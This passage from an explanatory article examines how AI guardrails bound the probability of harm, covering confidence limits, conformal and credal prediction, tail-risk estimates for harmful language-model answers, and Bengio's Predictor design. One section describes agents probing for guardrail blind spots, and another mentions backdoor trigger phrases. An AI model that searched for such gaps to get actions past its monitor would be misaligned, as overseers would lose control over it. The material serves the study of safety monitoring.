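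There is little theory on how long such a guardrail would remain overcautious. Cohen and Hutter's results cover only the long run. Cohen and colleagues do limit how often their imitator asks for help, by bounding the sum, over all steps, of the cubed probability of asking. In the travel-agent example, this bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the AI asked about 487 times. The simulation is far more encouraging than the theorem, but it used a small artificial world with the true model on the list.

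### Computing the bound

The bandit had only 1,024 hypotheses, so the researchers could calculate every weight exactly. There could be infinitely many hypotheses about a real utility, and even more so about the world at large. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network in advance to estimate the posterior, so that it can answer quickly when the agent proposes an action. Bengio argues that more computing power would bring these estimates closer to the exact posterior, even without more data, so safety could improve as computing power grows.

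Whether a hypothesis belongs to the plausible set depends on the total weight of every hypothesis ranked above it, and Bengio and colleagues expect the set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior alone. The guardrail also has to find the hypothesis in the set with the highest harm probability before the agent can act.

Drawing hypotheses at random according to their posterior weights would be a poor way to search. In the water example, ten draws would miss hypotheses 3, 4 and 5 about 20% of the time, and the guardrail would then find a highest harm probability of 0.01 or less and allow the update, even with a very small α. Bengio's 2024 post proposes drawing from the posterior that would apply if the action had caused harm, which favors hypotheses that would explain the harm. Hypotheses 3, 4 and 5 have a total weight of 0.92 in that posterior, so three draws would miss all of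 them less than once in 2,000 attempts. Bengio compares this to the way people hesitate when a plausible disaster comes to mind.

If the network wrongly gives a hypothesis almost no weight, drawing more samples from it won't reveal the error, because it will almost never produce that hypothesis. Bengio considers this the most serious kind of error, much worse than including a wrong hypothesis, which causes only needless refusals. He suggests searching with a second model that explores more widely, and checking that the network can represent published theories. His collaborator David Dalrymple has proposed proving mathematically that no plausible hypothesis gives harm a probability above the threshold, so that the guardrail wouldn't depend on luck in the search.

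A complete theory of the evidence may also be too large to compute with. Bengio and colleagues would like bounds that need only partial explanations, like the short stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. They would also need to correct for the network's remaining errors, because their theorems assume exact posteriors. Their 2026 design avoids the search for the most alarming plausible hypothesis by relying on a single estimate.

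## Getting an upper bound from tests and from trained predictors

The Bayesian harm bound needs a list of hypotheses that includes the true one, but such a list is rarely available for real systems. Engineers can instead test a system many times and calculate how high its rate of harm could plausibly be, or train a network to give a range of probabilities of harm for each action. Both methods give an upper bound to compare with C, and both assume that future cases will resemble past ones.

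### Counting harmless tests

Suppose the engineers install updates of one kind on a test system n times, independently, and none causes harm. If each installation had a harm probability of p, the chance of seeing no harm would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

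With C at 0.045, the guardrail could allow the update after 66 installations without harm. A limit of one in a million would require about three million, which would take nearly six years at one installation a minute. One harm in n tests raises the upper bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. For the same two limits, the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 requires 43 and about two million installations without harm.

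Clopper and Pearson published the general method in 1934. For any number of observed harms, the upper limit is the value of p at which observing that many or fewer would have a chosen small probability, and the lower limit is the value at which observing that many or more would. A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% equally between its two ends, so with no harms its upper end is about 3.7/n.

The 95% means that, whatever the true rate is, at most 5% of test campaigns will produce a limit below it. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate for this update is below 3/n. Calculating that probability would require a prior.

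The guarantee assumes that the tests are independent, that someone notices every harm, and that the tests draw on the same mix of cases as real use. The last assumption is the easiest to break. Suppose one test installation in 1,000 involves an old type of controller on which the update always fails. The engineers have a 37% chance of seeing no harm in 1,000 tests, and they would then quote a limit of 0.003. That limit is correct for the test system, but if a tenth of the utility's own controllers are the old type, the real rate of harm is 0.1.

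### A provable minimum

Language models give different answers to the same prompt, so a tester can ask how often one prompt leads to a harmful answer. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) compares the Clopper-Pearson interval with its own search method, allowing each 1,000 tokens (word fragments). For Microsoft's Phi-4 model, 1,000 tokens covered only about a dozen answers. None was harmful, so the Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful answer ran from 0 to about 0.26.

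Their method treats the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds one token. The model supplies the probability of every token, so the probability of a partial answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. The search works as follows:

1. It picks the most promising partial answer, using a score that combines the answer's probability with how closely the model's internal activity resembles a "harmful direction". The researchers find this direction by comparing 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers.
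2. It extends that partial answer with each of the 10 or 20 most probable next tokens.
3. If a checking program labels an extended answer harmful, the search adds its probability to a running total and stops extending it, since an answer that is already harmful stays harmful whatever follows.
4. It spends half the budget this way and the other half completing the most promising partial answers.

The total can never exceed the true probability of harm, because the search can only miss harmful answers. A poor choice of direction weakens the bound but doesn't make it wrong. The table gives the range of results over five levels of randomness in the model's word choice and the two numbers of next tokens.

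| Model and prompt | Upper limit from counting | Lower limit from counting | Lower bound from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive for authorised use | 0.25 to 0.28 | 0 | 0 to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, the same explosive for a bomb | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, software for hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 0.09 | 0 | 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
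| Llama 3.2 3B, robbing a bank | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

In one experiment, the search found an improbable opening token after which the model gave the harmful answer. Random sampling would almost never have produced that answer. But for the first three prompts, the checking program counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three listed words, so a warning that named a chemical could count as harmful.

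A lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. For example, if a million people sent the bank-robbery prompt at the setting with the highest bound, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be at least 74%. Under the three-way rule, a lower bound above C justifies a refusal, but permission requires an upper bound below C. In principle, the same tree gives an upper bound, which is 1 minus the total probability of the complete answers that the search has found harmless. But there are so many possible answers that this bound would usually stay close to 1.

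### Harms too rare to count

Counting harmful answers by brute force can take a very large number of samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama 3.1 8B's single most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

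To avoid taking 10,000 samples each time, they use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, collect harmful answers from that version, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, a harmful answer with a probability of 0.2 under the unsafe version and 0.0002 under the original counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and the estimates matched brute-force ones that used 10 to 20 times as many samples.

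The estimate is correct on average, which is a weaker guarantee than an upper bound. If the original model can cause harm in a way that the unsafe version rarely produces, most runs will miss it and give an estimate that is too low, while a rare run will give one that is far too high. Nazeri and colleagues similarly criticize such methods for giving estimates without guarantees.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so the figure for one request is a poor guide to the next. They therefore extrapolate from many requests to unseen ones using extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Suppose that 1 request in 100 has a harm probability above 0.0001, 1 in 1,000 has one above 0.001, and 1 in 10,000 has one above 0.01. If the pattern continues, 1 in 100,000 has a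 harm probability above 0.1, although nobody has tested that many. They report that such forecasts accurately predict both average and worst-case harm on unseen requests. The forecast assumes that the new requests come from the same source and that the pattern continues at higher harm probabilities. A secret phrase that makes a model misbehave every time would not show up in the pattern until somebody used it.

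Rare events are difficult to estimate even in models small enough to study fully. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the probability that a small model's top choice for its next token will be one particular token, when the true probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search for inputs that trigger the event often find none and so estimate the probability as zero. Another method, which recombines parts of the model's internal states as if they were independent, tends to overestimate it. The paper's own method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event becomes six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before.

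The best method depends on how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. When both errors count equally, the chain method does better than the recombining method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly ties with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates count much more, the recombining method can do better because it tends to overestimate. Researchers saw this tendency on models where they knew the true answer, and it doesn't guarantee that the next estimate will also be too high. A guardrail that treats such an estimate as an upper bound could still allow harm.

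### Allowing for doubt about the limit

A confidence limit says nothing about how bad things are if it turns out to be wrong. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and other software-reliability researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. Suppose an engineer is only 1 − x confident that the rate of harm is at most y. In the worst case consistent with that statement, the rate is exactly y with probability 1 − x, and harm is certain with probability x. The probability of harm on the next use is then

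(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

If the engineer is 99% confident that the rate is at most 0.001, the worst case is 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001 = 0.01099. Tightening the claim to one in a million at the same confidence lowers this only to about 0.010001, because the 1% chance that the claim is wrong still contributes 0.01. Being 99.95% confident that the rate is at most 0.0005 would bring the worst case down to about 0.001.

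This causes a problem for limits computed from test counts. If the engineers treat a 95% upper limit as a 95% degree of belief, x is 0.05 and the worst case is at least 0.05, however many clean tests they run, so a guardrail with C at 0.045 would always refuse. With a 99% limit, the update passes after about 128 clean installations, compared with 66 for the rule of three. Treating confidence levels as degrees of belief is also questionable, because the Clopper-Pearson guarantee is about how often the limit holds over repeated test campaigns.

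The full method updates the assessor's pre-test beliefs with the test results. As *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains, the assessor states a few facts about the prior, considers every prior that agrees with them, and reports the lowest confidence in the claim that any of these priors gives after the tests. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives the lowest probability of future failure-free operation in the same way and presents the work as an extension of robust Bayes.

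Suppose the engineer begins 90% confident that the rate is at most 0.001. The worst-case probability of harm is 0.1009, with the other 10% of the prior placed on certain harm. After 1,000 clean independent tests, it falls to about 0.00104. A single clean test rules out certain harm, so the worst case now places that 10% on a rate of about 0.002, at which all 1,000 tests would be clean about 13% of the time.

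This fall of nearly a hundredfold happens only if the tests can reveal the fault. If the engineer's doubt is that the code waits until it detects a working utility, clean tests don't reduce that doubt, and the worst case remains 0.1009. Dependence between tests also weakens the evidence. If every installation on one test controller must give the same result as the first, a thousand installations provide no more evidence than one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) works out the worst-case priors when tests may be correlated, which differ depending on whether failures came one after another.

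A worst-case prior is the worst case only for the question it was calculated for. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that reusing it for another question errs towards unjustified optimism. In the same example, suppose the question is now how confident the engineer should be that the rate is at most 0.001. Reusing the prior that puts the doubt at 0.002 gives a confidence of 96% after the 1,000 tests. But a prior that puts the doubt just above 0.001 fits the engineer's original statement equally well, and it leaves the confidence at 90% because the tests can hardly distinguish that rate from 0.001. A guardrail team that calculated its worst case for the chance of harm on the next action therefore can't reuse the same prior when a regulator asks about the long-run rate.

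### Networks that output a range

These figures each describe a group of cases that engineers tested together. To judge a particular action, a guardrail needs a predictor that uses the details of that action. An ordinary neural network gives one probability for each outcome, but researchers have developed several ways to get a range instead.

The simplest way to get an upper bound from trained predictors is to use an ensemble. You train perhaps ten networks from different random starting points and take the lowest and highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. The range measures how much their predictions differ, but because the networks were trained on the same data, they can all be wrong in the same way.

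A single network can also output a range directly. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) describes a network that puts weight on sets of outcomes as well as on single outcomes, which yields belief functions. If such a network gave 0.02 to "harm", 0.68 to "no harm" and 0.30 to "either", the lower and upper probabilities of harm would be 0.02 and 0.32. The design doesn't ensure that the 0.30 is large enough, because the network learns that figure from training data too.

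A third approach uses a set of priors. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior probability distribution over its connection weights and updates it with data. In *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023) choose several priors and several models of how the data arise, and train one network for each pair. They need to train networks only for the corners of the credal set. They report better results than an ensemble of Bayesian networks in predicting the motion of vehicles and in modelling blood glucose for an artificial pancreas. The method assumes that the chosen sets include the right prior and the right model of the data. The training is also approximate, so the final range may not contain every probability that exact updating would give.

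*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls a credal set valid if it contains the true probabilities of the outcomes. None of the three designs guarantees validity by itself.

### Likelihood cuts and what caution costs

The credal classifier of Löhr and colleagues judges each case by similar training examples. It keeps every distribution whose fit to those examples is at least α times as good as the best fit, where α is a plausibility threshold (not the α of the plausible set). If none of k similar cases did harm, the highest harm probability it keeps is 1 − α^(1/k), which is the Clopper-Pearson upper limit with α in place of 0.05. A threshold of 0.05 therefore gives the one-sided 95% limit, which the rule of three approximates. Löhr and colleagues use a threshold of 0.95 in several experiments, which corresponds to a confidence of only 5%. For large k, the 95%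 limit is nearly 60 times as high as the limit at this threshold, so a reader who mistook 0.95 for the confidence level would think the bound much more cautious than it is.

They combine the set with a rule that minimises the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst tenth. One test simulates a hospital that must either send each patient home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis has a loss of 20, while correct care has a loss of at most 2. Only about 6 of some 120 patients with an unusual form of sepsis appeared in the training data.

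Compared with an ordinary classifier, the credal method cut the average cost of the worst cases from 10.2 to 6.7 and raised the average cost over all patients from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the same cautious rule to a single estimate, or to the range from an ensemble, also reduced the worst costs, but it sent nearly everyone to intensive care and roughly tripled the average cost. The credal method's advantage was largest where evidence was scarce. When the training data included 30 of the unusual patients, the ensemble method did slightly better on the worst cases (6.36 against 6.49).

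The researchers built this test themselves, including the gap in its training data, so it shows what the method can do in conditions that suit it. They also measured coverage on photographs labelled by many people, treating the spread of labels as the true probabilities. They describe the coverage as high for sets of that width and leave open whether the method can have a formal guarantee.

In a second test, an agent plans a drive from past data. The short route crosses three hazardous squares, each with a 10% chance of a crash. The agent that used single estimates earned an average reward of 19.1 and crashed in 27% of drives. A risk-averse agent that also used single estimates drove into the hazard whenever the data contained no crash, because it estimated the risk as zero. The credal agent took a long detour, never crashed and earned 14.

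The detour was available only because the data included 1,000 observations of every safe square. With α at 0.15, a square with no crashes in 1,000 observations has an upper crash probability of 0.0019, and the 25-square detour has one of 0.046. With only 20 observations of each square, the detour's upper crash probability would have been about 0.91. A cautious agent would then have no good option, and neither would a guardrail that checks a long plan step by step with too little evidence for each step.

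### Calibrating on held-back cases

Conformal prediction turns the output of almost any predictor into a set of outcomes with a coverage guarantee. Suppose engineers hold back 999 past actions with known outcomes and score how odd each outcome looks given the action. For a new action, the guardrail scores "harm" the same way and counts the held-back cases with scores at least as high. If there are 19, the p-value for harm is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.02. If the new action is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally probable, the probability that the true outcome's p-value is t or less is at most t.

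*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the p-values define a credal set. Once the highest p-value is raised to 1, the upper probability of an event is the highest p-value among its outcomes. In this example, the upper probability of harm is 0.02, so the guardrail allows the action. *Inferential models and the decision-theoretic implications of the validity property* (Martin, 2021) studies the same kind of reliability for statistical claims. The upper probability of a true claim should fall to 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time. Martin proves that methods with this property seldom make an action look much better than it would to someone with more information.

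For rare harms, though, this guarantee is of little use. It ensures only that at most 4.5% of all actions both receive an upper probability of harm of 0.045 or less and turn out to be harmful. Among allowed actions with an upper probability that low, more than 4.5% could still be harmful. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a guardrail that allowed everything would meet the standard.

If the engineers calibrated on harmful actions alone, the guardrail would allow at most 4.5% of harmful actions. But with n harmful examples, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the guardrail could not allow any action until it had at least 22 examples. An unprecedented harm has no examples, so the p-value is always 1 and the guardrail refuses every action.

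Raising the highest p-value to 1 can also hide that an action is unlike anything in the guardrail's records. If both outcomes look odd, with p-values of 0.01 for harm and 0.015 for no harm, the upper probability of harm is still 0.01 after the adjustment, and the guardrail allows the action. Chau and colleagues note that the adjustment removes the warning that a low maximum gives, and that one can report the original maximum separately. A guardrail should refuse when that maximum is low.

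Conformal coverage is also only an average over cases, so it can hide failures on the most dangerous actions, as in the exploding-bandit experiment. Chau and colleagues prove that when common conformal methods are used to predict a quantity, such as water pressure, any measure of the credal set's uncertainty is the same for every input. Such a measure therefore can't identify the inputs on which the predictor is weakest.

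Some methods calibrate the credal set itself. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) draws a ball of distributions around a small model's output and uses a larger model's outputs on unlabelled data to choose the radius, so the set can only be as trustworthy as the larger model. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) aims to build sets that cover the true distribution. Its tests on synthetic data target 90% coverage and approximate each true distribution with between 1 and 100 draws. Repeated draws are easy to simulate, but a water utility would struggle to get them because each real update gives only one outcome, harm or no harm.

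### Unfamiliar inputs

Coverage measured on familiar cases may not hold when the inputs change. Caprio and colleagues point out that conformal methods can't be applied directly to data from a new source without more examples from that source. Ensembles and sets of priors need no calibration data, and the hope is that their ranges widen automatically on unfamiliar inputs.

Löhr and colleagues tested this hope with networks trained on images of blood cells. They compared the uncertainty of each credal set for blood cells and for other medical images the networks had never seen. The score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

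| Source of the range | Tissue slides (PathMNIST) | Other microscope images (TissueMNIST) | Retina images | Breast images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest of an ensemble | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Set of priors | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Likelihood cut on whole networks | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood cut on similar examples | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The first three methods were usually more certain about the retina and breast images than about the blood cells. A guardrail with this weakness would give its tightest bounds to actions unlike those it learned from. The same methods did much better with networks trained on everyday photographs, where the ensemble and the likelihood cut on whole networks scored between 0.91 and 0.97 and the set of priors between 0.87 and 0.91. The fourth method is the researchers' own. For the set of priors, they used settings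 suggested by a software library because the original paper doesn't list any.

The fourth method widens its range when a case has few similar training examples, but it measures similarity using the network's internal representation. If the network represents a harmful command in nearly the same way as a routine one, the method treats all the evidence that routine commands are safe as evidence that the harmful command is safe. The researchers list this dependence as a limitation that needs study.

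### Agents that look for blind spots

An accidental change in the inputs is easier to handle than an agent that chooses its actions partly by what the guardrail will allow. Suppose the upper bound is too low for 1 in 100 kinds of action. A random proposal has a 1% chance of being one of these. An agent that can try 100 different ways of doing the same thing has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and with 500 ways the chance is over 99%, if the attempts are independent. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training that rewards finished tasks and penalises refusals would favour whatever gets through the guardrail.

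Conformal prediction's guarantee fails when new actions depend on the predictor's mistakes, because those actions are no longer exchangeable with the held-back ones. Tests that found no harm lose their value for the same reason, since nobody chose the tested actions for their ability to pass the guardrail. The theorem behind the Bayesian harm bound allows each observation to depend on all earlier ones, but it requires exact posteriors and a list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

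In the work on wording by Angell and colleagues, changes that nobody designed as attacks moved the probability of harm by orders of magnitude, which suggests there is a lot of room for such a search. Among the trained predictors, the closest test to such a search is in Manchingal's thesis, which alters images slightly to mislead the network and reports that the network with weights on sets of outcomes is more robust than traditional ones. A fixed method of altering images is a much weaker attack than one by an agent that learns from each refusal.

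If the engineers can list the variations an agent might try, they can correct for the search. To be 95% confident in the limits for 1,000 variations at once, they need 99.995% confidence in each limit. The rule of three then becomes about 9.9/n, so each variation needs 3.3 times as many clean tests as it would alone. With C at 0.045, each variation needs about 215 clean installations, which makes 215,000 altogether unless the engineers can show that some variations are equivalent.

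When nobody can list the variations, the engineers can limit the search. They can withhold the guardrail's probabilities from the agent, cap the number of attempts at a task, and send the task to a person after several refusals. Recalibrating on actions the agent proposed after release also helps, but the engineers have to repeat it whenever the agent changes, and someone has to find out which of the allowed actions did harm.

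## What AI developers use now: posterior estimates, relative risk and "cannot rule out" decisions

The guardrail in Claude Code outputs a yes-or-no decision without calculating a probability, and the newest design from Bengio's group calculates single probabilities instead of ranges. Companies use worst-case reasoning more, though informally, when they decide how dangerous to assume a new model is.

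### Comparing an answer with silence

Bengio and colleagues published the new design in June 2026 and revised it in July. It is a set of requirements and proofs, not a finished system. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio helps lead, presents the design as a guardrail for the most capable AI systems and describes the proofs as a formal case that rests on assumptions.

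The core is a neural network called the Predictor. Given a statement and some context, it returns a probability that the statement is true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, calculated from a fixed dataset and a prior over causal models of the world, which serve as the hypotheses. The data represent facts and claims differently. If a website states that the Earth is flat, the network learns only that the website made the claim, and must estimate separately whether the claim is true.

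Software around the Predictor decides whether to release its answer. Designers specify a harm event H, and the software uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of H if it releases the answer and if it releases nothing. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure leads to harm, so the software returns no prediction.

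The comparison uses log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The quantity that matters is

excess = log-odds of H if the answer is released − log-odds of H if nothing is released,

with negative values counted as zero. The software withholds the answer if the excess is at or above a threshold, T. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.001 with silence and 0.002 with the answer. The log-odds are −6.91 and −6.21, so the excess is about 0.69, the logarithm of 2. An excess of 0.69 always means that the answer doubles the odds of harm.

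| Harm probability with silence | Harm probability with the answer | Probability added | Log-odds excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.69 |
| 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.299 | 6.06 |
| One in a billion | One in a million | About one in a million | 6.91 |

A guardrail that minimises expected loss would use the third column and, with C at 0.045, release the answer in the first, third and fifth rows. With T at 0.5, the log-odds rule releases it only in the third. The log-odds rule is therefore stricter about rare harms, and it treats the first two rows alike although the second adds 133 times as much probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues make the rule less strict for the very rarest harms by raising any probability below a small floor to that floor before taking log-odds. With a floor of one in a million, the excess in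 the last row would be zero. Designers have to choose both the floor and T.

The toxin example doesn't give the probability of harm if the AI stays silent, and the decision depends on it. If the user could easily find the recipe elsewhere and that probability was 29%, the excess would be only 0.05, and the guardrail would release the answer for most values of T.

The rule also assumes that silence is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a guardrail for an agent's actions needs a conservative default action.

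### One posterior in place of a worst case

The 2025 harm bound took the highest harm probability among the plausible hypotheses. The 2026 rule uses the posterior probability, which averages over them. The difference matters when a plausible hypothesis gives harm a high probability but has little weight, because it can set the bound but barely changes the average.

Suppose the probability of harm at the utility is 0.001 if the guardrail refuses the update. Nearly all the posterior weight is on hypotheses under which installing the update leaves that probability unchanged, but one ten-thousandth is on the hypothesis that the code comes from an attacker, under which the probability is 0.9. The average probability of harm after installation is 0.00109, so the excess relative risk is 0.09, and a guardrail with T at 0.5 allows the update. A guardrail using the harm bound would take 0.9 as the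 probability of harm and refuse, as long as α was small enough to keep the attacker hypothesis in the plausible set.

Comparing with a small baseline makes the new rule more sensitive than a plain posterior average. The attacker hypothesis needs a weight of only about 1 in 900 to produce an excess of 0.69, but about 1 in 20 to push the average above a C of 0.045. The new rule's decision still depends on whether the weight is nearer 1 in 900 or 1 in 10,000, whereas the harm bound requires only that the weight be large enough for the hypothesis to be in the plausible set.

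Bengio and colleagues do not explain why they went back to a single estimate. They cite the earlier Scientist AI proposal but not the harm bound paper, although Bengio and Cohen worked on both that paper and the new one. The open problems listed in the harm bound paper, overcaution and the difficulty of finding the most alarming plausible hypothesis, would be good reasons, but it is a guess that they were the actual ones. The new paper does not report a failed attempt to solve these problems or compare the two rules.

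In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the system would give a confidence interval around each probability and could reject questions when it was not confident in its answer. This interval covers the network's error in approximating the posterior. Disagreement about harm between two well-supported hypotheses would not widen it, because the posterior averages over them and the network could estimate that average precisely.

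The paper includes a version of this margin. If the network's estimate is within δ of the posterior with high probability, then an estimate below C − δ shows, with the same probability, that the posterior is below C. With C at 0.045 and δ at 0.005, the water utility's figure of 0.0411 would no longer pass, because it is above 0.04. A margin of that size would be useless for the log-odds rule. If silence has a harm probability of exactly 0.001 and the estimate for the answer is 0.002, an error of up to 0.001 in that estimate means the true excess in log-odds could be anything from 0 to 1.10. Rare harms need a very small δ, and Bengio and colleagues leave the size of the error to future work.

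### Epistemic caution

A guardrail's most dangerous error is confidence that an action is safe when the evidence does not support it. Bengio and colleagues define epistemic caution to exclude that error. Choose a small number ρ. The Predictor fails on a question if

- it gives a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ, or
- it gives a probability above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ.

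With ρ at 0.01, for example, a Predictor fails if it estimates the probability of harm at 0.004 and the posterior is 0.02. A family of Predictors is epistemically cautious if the share of questions in deployment that produce such failures shrinks to zero as training continues.

The proof takes one step. On every failure, the Predictor is more than ρ/2 away from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor gets arbitrarily close to the posterior on all but a vanishing share of questions, so the share of failures must vanish too. The only difficult part is justifying that assumption, which they support with informal arguments about how training should behave.

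The result concerns shares of questions, so a fully trained Predictor could still be overconfident about a few. Bengio and colleagues note this and suggest wide margins where safety is critical. Bengio acknowledges in the interview that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could seek out such questions. He intends to build the agent from the Predictor itself, so that the two would not be separately trained opponents.

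### What the safety theorem bounds

The paper's main theorem also gives an upper bound on a probability, here the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail over a whole period of use raises the log-odds of H by more than a set amount compared with never answering. Designers choose this amount separately from T.

Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. They then define two quantities:

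- R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random.
- K is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

The dangerous share in each band is at most K × R, so the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is also at most K × R, no matter how training distributes its results among the bands. If R were one in a billion and K were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If R were 0.01 and K were 100, the bound would be 1, which every probability satisfies.

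Bengio and colleagues' argument that R is small relies on harms that need many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental health chatbot gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical replies each, so the guardrail has to misjudge 10,000 replies in the same direction. If each misjudgement had an independent probability of 0.01, the probability of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this figure illustrative and do not use independence in the theorem. The illustration is weak because the errors may not be independent. A network that has learned to underrate the risk of one style of conversation could make all 10,000 errors for that one reason, and the chance of that might be closer to 0.01 than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues concede in an appendix that dangerous Predictors may be less rare if the errors that matter line up with directions in which the network can vary with little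 penalty.

The argument that K is small is that no training signal rewards the network for what happens after people receive its answers, so only accidental correlations steer it towards the dangerous group. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that a Predictor would develop hidden aims, but it does not measure K. Bengio and colleagues accept that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. They propose training many networks from random starting points and searching each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

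As with the harm bound, small risks can add up, even for an ideal Predictor that is identical to the posterior. If 100 answers each had an excess of 0.05 and the excesses added up, the probability of harm would rise from 0.001 to about 0.13. Bengio and colleagues therefore list as an extra assumption that the ideal Predictor is safe over a whole period of use, and suggest a risk budget. A total budget of 0.69, split evenly over 100 answers, would allow each about 0.007.

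"Dangerous" is also defined relative to the posterior, not the true world. If an attacker hypothesis has a weight of 1 in 10,000, the theorem would count installing the update as an excess of 0.09, even if that hypothesis is true and the utility faces a 0.9 probability of harm. The theorem also does not cover deliberate misuse.

### Danger levels that developers could not rule out

Companies that release AI models also make decisions about whole models. They define danger levels in advance, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards for a model that reaches one. Since 2025, they have repeatedly applied those safeguards without establishing that a model had reached the relevant level.

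Anthropic applied stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said in the announcement that it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had been able to rule this out clearly for every earlier model, but not for Opus 4.

OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which browses and carries out tasks on a computer. Its system card, the safety document published with a release, reports no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but OpenAI still treated the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. In February 2026 the company took the same precaution in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached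 "Critical", the level above High, in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level.

These decisions resemble refusing when the upper probability exceeds a cutoff, because "we could not rule it out" means that nobody showed that danger was improbable under every plausible account of the model. Under the three-way rule, the companies treated undecided cases as dangerous.

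The precaution also costs less than refusing to release the model. A company that wrongly assumes danger pays for extra monitoring and blocks some legitimate requests, but it can still release the model. If that mistake would lose $10 million and missing a real danger would lose $10 billion, the precaution is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above about 0.001. Such a low cutoff would explain why a company might act on weak evidence of danger.

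But the companies did not state a set of hypotheses, an upper probability or a cutoff for these decisions. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would describe any upper probability above zero, and no finite number of tests could bring that probability down to zero. Anthropic did clear its earlier models, so it must have been willing to ignore some possibilities. Without a stated cutoff, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's was one in ten or one in 10,000, whether two companies use the same one, or whether a later model passed because the evidence improved or because the cutoff became looser.

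A company could attach a numerical threshold to "cannot rule out". Suppose 60 novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model's help, and none succeeds. The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 4.9%. A company that required a limit below 1% would have to report that it could not yet rule out the danger, and that it would need about 300 participants without a success to do so. Critics could then dispute the 1% threshold or argue that the participants were less determined than real attackers, whereas if the company says only "cannot rule out", they can dispute only its judgement.

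### When a regulator's forbidden set has to be credal

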